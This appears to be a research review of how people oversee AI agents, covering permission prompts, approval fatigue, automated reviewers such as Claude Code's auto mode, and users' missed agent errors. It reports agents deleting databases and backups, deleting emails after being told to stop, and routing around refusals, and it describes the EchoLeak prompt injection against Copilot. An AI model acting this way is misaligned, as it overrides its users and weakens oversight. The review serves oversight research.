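Evidence from other parts of the world is thinner. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports early results from the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, in which more than a thousand people answered questions about agents. Around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting when the stakes are high, even if this makes them slower. Most held the builders of AI primarily accountable, rather than users or regulators. About a third of Asian participants said they generally trusted AI companies. Asian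 participants had less confidence in their governments, while Europeans were more inclined to trust public institutions. Participants from Africa and the Middle East trusted AI moderately and strongly wanted human oversight.

These regional contrasts are tentative, partly because the published summary gives no fieldwork dates or sampling method. If a thousand people were spread evenly over five regions, each region would have about 200 respondents and a margin of error of around seven points, even with perfect random sampling. The questions were also about what people want from agents, so the answers cannot show whether people in Asia or Africa know more or less about them than people in the UK. Comparing knowledge would take national surveys on the scale of DSIT's.

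### Which groups know least

Age produces the clearest differences on almost every measure.

| Measure | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Knows "a lot" or "a fair amount" about AI (DSIT) | 84% (16–19) | 9% (85 and over) |
| Has heard "a lot" about chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | 66% (18–29) | 20% (65 and over) |
| Ever uses a chatbot (Gottfried and colleagues) | 66% (18–29) | 23% (65 and over) |
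| Would use financial AI that acts alone (FCA) | 27% (18–24) | 7% (75 and over) |
| Can explain generative AI at least partly (DRCF) | 58% (18–34) | 42% (55 and over) |
| Picks the right definition of it (DRCF) | 68% (18–34) | 72% (55 and over) |

Only the last row tests knowledge, and the gap disappears there. That result probably overstates how much older people in general know, because the DRCF recruited its sample from an online panel, and older people who fill in web surveys are unlikely to be typical of their age group. In DSIT's survey, 22% of people aged 75 to 84 and 54% of those aged 85 and over had not used the internet in the previous three months. The FCA also used an online panel. Both set quotas to match the population on characteristics such as age and region, and the FCA added one for internet ability, but quotas can't make an online panel include people who are offline. DSIT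 wrote to randomly chosen addresses and offered a paper form, so its figures are the best guide to older people, although only about one in five of the adults it tried to reach took part.

People with higher incomes and more education are also more familiar with AI. Among lower-income Americans, 20% had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income Americans. In the UK, 75% of people with a degree had recently used generative AI, compared with 19% of those with no qualifications. Age may explain part of that gap, since older people are less likely to have qualifications. Willingness to hand over control is less consistently related to financial circumstances. Only 14% of people with household incomes under £15,000 would use financial AI that acts alone, compared with 20% of consumers overall, but 28% of people the FCA classes as financially vulnerable would.

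Much of the data on disability and language is missing. DSIT found that 59% of disabled adults could do most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults, but its report breaks down AI use only by age, qualification and region. In Pew's survey, English-speaking Asian Americans appear to be the best informed group, with 68% having heard a lot about chatbots. That figure excludes Asian Americans who don't speak English, who are likely to have the most trouble questioning an agent that works in English.

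It is therefore hard to say whether the people most exposed to automated decisions know the least about them. Some evidence suggests they do, since people on low incomes and disabled people are more likely than others to depend on benefits, and they report less familiarity with AI or weaker digital skills. But the finding that 18% of people know AI is used in benefit decisions covers the whole public. Claimants might know more because they deal with the system, or they might know less.

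Asking people whether an automated system has ever made a decision about them would not establish how many people such decisions have affected. A traveller whose insurer used an AI agent to refuse her claim may not know that an agent was involved. She would answer no, and the survey would wrongly count her as unaffected.

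## How users grant permissions and approve an agent's actions

The FCA survey asked people how much authority they would give a hypothetical financial AI. People who use a real agent set its authority in a settings menu or through permission prompts, which ask them to allow or refuse the agent's next action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these use one or more of three designs. The user can approve each action as it comes up, let a second AI model review the actions instead, or set rules in advance.

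### What the user sees in each design

If the wedding guest approves each action, her agent stops before it opens her inbox, before it emails the hotel and before it pays. Each time, she sees a description of the action and buttons to allow or deny it. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode worked this way when Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June 2026. They found no way to turn the prompts off or approve anything in advance.

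A permission prompt helps only if the user can understand its description of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and the prompt showed a dense script of several chained commands. One option was to let Codex run a general-purpose editing command without asking again. Short prompts can be just as hard to understand, because approving a request to run a setup file authorises whatever code the file contains.

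An automated reviewer is a model that checks an agent's actions in place of the user. Users see much less this way, since the agent keeps working and only occasionally asks for their input. In Codex, automated review was off by default. Once turned on, it covered every tool in the session.

Standing rules are much like the permissions for apps on a phone. In Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a user can set each type of action, such as drafting an email, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Of 21 research proposals, some let people write rules in ordinary sentences, and others have a model predict the rules from the request, so the user doesn't have to write any. None fully combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement by ordinary code, which applies a rule the same way every time.

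Commercial products mix these designs, sometimes without telling the user. Michael and Roesner set Claude to "Needs approval" for drafting emails, but it created a draft without asking. The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A model seemed to be approving some actions without the user's knowledge, and apparently the only way to prevent this was to disable the tool entirely. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably believe that Claude would not create drafts without her approval.

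They also found that Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it if the user went back to it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI had launched with the promise that users were always in control, offered no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking. These products change quickly, so the companies may have fixed some of this since.

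### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate alone cannot show that users are inattentive, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in fifty deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 98%. Rejected plans are not a clean comparison either. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another method, and she can check a plan against what she wanted more easily than she can check a single command.

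Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, is a more convincing explanation, given developers' own accounts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents probably overstated their diligence, so even fewer may read prompts carefully.

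In the same survey, though, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Focusing on risky requests is sensible, but it works only if users can recognize them.

Many users also avoid prompts by writing very broad rules. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer was very little review.

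Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including deleted work, leaked passwords and security flaws that had not yet done harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not tell the user enough to judge. Mistakes by the model (168 reports) and weak safeguards in the surrounding software (218) were more common causes. The reports come from bug trackers, forums and social media, so they don't show how often approval fails.

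Approval fatigue also undermines permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that a user may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, and that the system would then turn those careless approvals into a standing permission.

### Testing people against an automated reviewer

Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also had auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, review the same commands.

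The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer caught 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that 800 commands were caught only by the reviewer and 6 only by the testers. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
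| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the human and the reviewer both had to approve a command before it ran, only the 110 that both missed would get through. Together they would catch 943, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer would catch alone.

The human adds so little partly because the testers did worst on the commands that the model reviewer missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5%) it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

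This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a reviewer in place. They might be more attentive if the reviewer spared them most of the prompts, or less attentive if they thought it had already caught anything serious.

Testers' detection rate also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the rates compare different people. Unless the dangerous command came at a random point, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

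Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The code belonged to a test environment, so the testers had no stake in it. A developer protecting her own company's database would presumably take more care. Even if real stakes tripled the testers' detection rate, they would catch about 41% of the commands, less than half the share the reviewer caught. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study compares them with the reviewer only on missed detections.

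### How the reviewer decides and what it misses

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the user's project. The reviewing model first checks most other actions with a quick filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully to avoid blocking harmless work.

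The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. The reviewer treats anything the user has not authorised as forbidden. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a job with a similar name on a shared computer system, the reviewer should block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user takes over the decisions.

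In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to tidy up some proposed changes, for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

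Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This only weakly supports the experiment's findings, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. Those in auto mode may have been doing safer work.

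A reviewer can also guard against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads make it act against its user. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so the reviewer had few successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that automated review helps. With the GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, compared with about 6% when an automated reviewer checked its actions.

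### When people write their own rules

All this evidence comes from coding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), by contrast, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

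The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
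|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Requiring users to approve each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than having them write their own rules (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the rules (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some people to the rules group later, without random assignment, and excluding them made both differences slightly larger.

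The reviewer model in this experiment could flag actions but not block them. It flagged all seven overreach actions, and participants then approved nearly half of them. If its flags had been final, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. People who were asked to approve each action stopped only about 6% of the necessary ones.

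Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Yan did not collect their reasons, but their earlier answers suggest that they sometimes chose "ask" because one rule had to cover actions they wanted handled differently. Before the task, they had judged two examples in each category, such as paying a small fee for something they had requested and buying an extra they had not. In 66 of the 140 cases they judged the two differently, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. If someone wants the airport ride but not the lounge pass, for example, neither "allow" nor "never" works as a rule for spending money. In another 52 cases they had wanted the assistant to ask about both examples, and nearly all of those became "ask" rules too.

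The choices about private information are harder to explain this way. None of the necessary actions used it, so "never" would not have blocked any of them, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They did not know what would come up that day and may have wanted to keep the option open.

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and the rules group then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. That rate is partly due to selection, because people who had chosen "never" no longer saw prompts for those actions, leaving the prompts to people more willing to say yes. But when automatic blocks and approvals are also counted, 60% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment cannot confirm this. Participants felt similarly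 in control in all three groups, so a user's sense of control is weak evidence of how well a design protects her.

Even a "never" rule can let through actions it should block, because software has to work out which actions the rule covers. Yan built a prototype that used a model to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

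### Why the two experiments differ

People who approved each action stopped 60% of the overreach in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands. Session length probably explains only a little of this difference. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and Anthropic's testers answered many more. But even early in a session, the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

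The frequency of bad requests is a more likely cause. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so someone who had just refused a lounge pass had reason to expect another unwanted request. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. Passi and Singh similarly argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent.

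The wording of the prompts and the attention users give them probably matter as well. Almost anyone who sees "Read your private messages" knows what is about to happen, while a technical command takes expertise and effort to interpret. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and the prompts interrupted it.

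The two experiments also measured different things. One involved dangerous commands, which hardly anyone would want. In Yan's study, 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach, but some of them may have been glad of the call, so approving an unrequested action is not necessarily a mistake.

Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so neither gives a good estimate for an everyday shopping or travel agent. Such an agent may describe its actions as plainly as the one in Yan's experiment, but its rate of serious mistakes will probably be closer to the low rate in Anthropic's. People might then score between 14% and 60%.

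### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and step in when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% among newer users.

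Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching the agent and intervening. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users are more vigilant. A user who approves each step can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Only some interruptions correct the agent. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

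Programmers are also better able than most users to supervise this way, because they can run the code and see whether it works. A traveller, for example, cannot test a nonrefundable ticket before the agent buys it.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules that would require a human to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, but two studies give reasons to doubt that compulsory approval would protect people much. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands, and participants in Yan's experiment approved 40% of the overreach even though their prompts were far easier.

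### What is lost when the reviewer takes over

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, although the published safety data covered only Claude Code. An automated reviewer will therefore make approval decisions for many people who have never written code.

Users who click "allow" without reading lose little protection when an automated reviewer approves actions for them. But a prompt does show them what the agent is about to do. If the reviewer works silently, they may never learn that their agent reads their messages to fill in a form. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done.

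She also loses some of her say over taste and privacy. In Yan's reviewer group, exactly half of the participants accepted the $12 travel insurance and the other half refused it. A reviewer that made the decision itself would have to guess whether its user wanted the insurance. It could ask when in doubt, but each question would bring back some of the burden the reviewer was supposed to remove.

How much users can learn about the reviewer depends on the product. Claude Code lets people list the default rules, add their own and switch auto mode off, which is useful to programmers willing to read the rules. Users could not switch off the hidden review that Michael and Roesner found in the Claude chatbot, and they had no reason to suspect it existed.

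Users can also find it hard to tell what an agent does after a refusal. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he denied several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected his refusals. When an automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent may also try another route, and the user may not know that anything had been blocked.

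This kind of reviewer also does not check whether the agent is doing the job well. A flight that lands too late for the wedding still fits the guest's request, so a reviewer that looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions would have no reason to block it. Without an approval prompt, the guest would not see the arrival time until the agent had bought the ticket.

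## Whether users notice an agent's mistakes

A user who never sees an approval prompt can still check the work after the agent finishes. She has more time then and can compare the result with what she asked for. But a wrong result can look right, and people often miss such mistakes even when they check.

### An experiment with planted errors

The most detailed evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, such as adding up members' bills or building the waiting list for a class. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For another two, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Its code for each of the remaining two contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants had to pass the checks before handing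 in their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

In the billing task, the program was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silent defect made it ignore refunds as well. If a member paid $50 and then got it refunded, her total should have been zero, but the program would have returned $50. Someone who tested it only with ordinary charges and cancellations would have seen nothing wrong. To find the error, a user had to test a charge with a matching refund or read the code closely.

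Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They fixed 27.8% in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second. The rate also depended heavily on the error. Nine of the 12 people who encountered the billing defect fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one. The overall rate is therefore specific to these six errors and can't be used to predict how often people would catch an agent's mistakes in general.

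When people missed a silent defect, they were usually still confident in the work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). In both rounds, their average confidence was less than 0.3 points higher when they fixed a defect than when they missed one.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task they got right. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. They typed for a smaller share of that time, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate users as less attentive when they are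 checking more carefully.

### Where the checking broke down

Few participants simply trusted the agent. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required checks, for example by running the code again or asking the agent about it. The table shows the results of these extra checks. Between rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had performed.

| What participants did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
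|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed one more defect in each round by other means, such as correcting the code directly.

In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic. Participants reran the example that came with the task, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One more careful participant noticed that the example never tested whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, as required. The program failed a quick test of this.

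In five tasks, a participant ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the output meant. Similarly, a wedding guest might check that the names, date and price on her booking confirmation are correct, but read the arrival time without realising that it conflicts with the ceremony.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at finding the agent's errors than people who rarely did. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This is a problem because agents let people produce work that they could not have done themselves, and such work is also the hardest for them to check.

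### After an obvious failure

An obvious failure could make people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user said that discovering a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) when the agent had visibly failed in the previous task, but only 9.1% (1 of 11) when it had completed a task correctly since the failure. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure restores attention only briefly, and that a single success can undo the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the lower figure comes from six people.

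The drop to 9.1% is also larger than fading attention would explain. Participants fixed 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure sharpened people's attention for only one task, the rate should have returned to about that level. A rate of 9.1% would mean that a failure followed by a success left people much less careful than no failure at all. Chance probably explains part of the drop, since one fixed defect in a group of 11 tasks changes the rate by nine percentage points. The published counts may also be off by one, because they add up to 13 defects fixed after a visible failure, while the reported overall rate of 40% for those tasks corresponds to 14.

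### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

Some websites also try to mislead people who shop and book online. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each containing one dark pattern. Dark patterns are designs, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing, that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Each of the 22 participants used eight of the sites alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, on the other eight.

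Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing, or let it continue, which counted as approval. Averaged across the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 of the 16 sites, but their figures show an improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two.

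Some of the improvement came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. So the supervisor's judgement probably mattered most on those five.

| Type of manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing wording | 46% | 82% |
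| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

On the sites where Operator asked for help, supervisors did better than people working alone but still failed to stop the manipulation nearly half the time. About 11 people handled each site in each condition, so the rates for individual sites are imprecise.

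The study may also overstate how well users supervise agents, because participants lost nothing by stopping the agent. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. A real user who stops her agent has to do the task herself or give it up, so she might be slower to object.

Supervisors avoided more of the manipulation but noticed less of it. They reported seeing nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags and realised only after returning to the site that the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

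Tang and colleagues tested agents from the first half of 2025, including ones built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *SusBench*, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They added dark patterns to 55 real websites and tested five agents and 29 people, but none of the people supervised an agent. Both people and agents avoided preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information less than half the time, but they avoided cruder methods, such as fake reviews or buttons that shame the customer for saying no, over 85% of the time.

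Current agents may well be less gullible, but people have not changed. Of the 29 participants, 25 assumed that the added tricks were part of the original websites, because the tricks looked like what they saw online every day. If an agent misses the same tricks as its user, supervision helps least where it is most needed. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the human testers likewise did worst on the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had missed.

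### Whether a clearer record helps

Most agents keep a record of what they did, and a better record might make mistakes easier to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues examined this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent that lists its steps and takes screenshots as it works. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and they still did not get the right answer. The estimate was in the agent's record, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

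The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. This comparison is only suggestive, because each summary came with different questions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, since it may show that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread a price there.

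In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a design that combined the checklist with highlighted screenshots and links to the original websites, comparing it with an ordinary record for an agent running on GPT-5. People judged answers correctly 77.1% of the time with the new design (37 of 48 judgements) and 72.9% with the ordinary record (35 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design. The new design's small advantage therefore came entirely from two right answers that people using the ordinary record had wrongly rejected.

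When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary record, though with so few participants this difference could be chance. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new design, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

The green ticks on the checklist may explain this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Such a checklist makes the agent's claims easier to read, whether or not they are true.

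The list of assumptions seems more promising, and participants liked it. For the wedding guest, the most useful line in the record might be "assumed that any arrival on Saturday would do". The final study could not show whether listing assumptions helped by itself, because it tested all the changes together. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves. Few people would do that for every task they gave an agent, and it may have hidden some of the benefit.

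### Failures that an attentive user cannot see

All these experiments gave people something to find, but real failures vary more. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure between people and AI systems. Four of the types describe what the user could see and whether seeing it helped.

| What the user could see | Incidents | Example |
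|---|---|---|
| Too little of what the agent was doing | 38 | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs |
| A result with no sign of the error | 152 | A coding agent reversed an access check, which let in the people it should have blocked |
| The failure, but too late to prevent it | 60 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
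| The failure, but attempts to stop it did not work | 42 | An agent went on deleting emails after its user repeatedly told it to stop |

Only the 152 incidents with no sign of an error resemble the silent defects in the programming experiment. A careful user could have found some of those errors. The reversed access check came from an agent made by the company Lovable and shipped in more than 170 applications. Anyone who had tried to log in to one of them without permission could have discovered it. Closer attention would have made little difference in the nine-second deletion. The user needed a limit on what the agent could delete, or a backup it could not reach.

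Greater autonomy seems to make late discovery more common. Systems that were leading the task accounted for only about a third of all the incidents, but for 54 of the 60 in which the failure became visible too late. The counts do not measure how common each failure is in everyday use, and they almost certainly understate hidden failures, because a failure that nobody discovers cannot enter a database.

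A prompt injection attack can be invisible to the user. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw that exposed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and company documents, to such an attack. An outsider only had to send the employee an email. When Copilot later processed the email, instructions in it could make Copilot retrieve and leak internal information. The employee did not have to click on anything or make an unusual request.

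Neither vigilance nor AI literacy would have kept her from leaking the documents, because she had no suspicious step to refuse and no wrong answer to check. Only the companies that ran the system could have protected her, for instance by limiting what the assistant could retrieve or where it could send it. Copilot already had a filter meant to detect hidden instructions, but even the organisation with the best view of the system did not stop the attack.

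### Whether reliance erodes the skill to oversee

People may also get worse at noticing mistakes as they come to rely on agents. Part of the concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which specialists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI gave them a wrong suggestion. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy.

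Automation bias affects a single decision, but over time automation could also weaken the skill needed to make such decisions. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its human operator gets, but the operator still has to step in when the machine fails. The operator then faces a rare and difficult case with skills they have hardly used.

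Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that users who hand over a task stop practising it and lose track of the details, so they are less able to judge the agent's plan or take over from it. Beginners may never learn the task. They also describe the risk of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads well, and the agents learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval even more likely. They do not claim to have observed this loop.

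One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. These arguments give good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but they do not establish that people's skills decline. The paper reports no new data, and much of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

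Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and records would help with this problem, but warn that explanations can also increase unjustified trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the clearer record they tested had this effect.

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as they work. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after this technology became routine at Polish clinics, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. Differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall, and Sánchez treats it as a warning sign that still needs testing.

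A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
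|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The trial also makes a fall as large as the Polish one look unlikely, at least under similar conditions. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell to about 0.73 times their earlier level. For all the Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.11, where 1 means no change.

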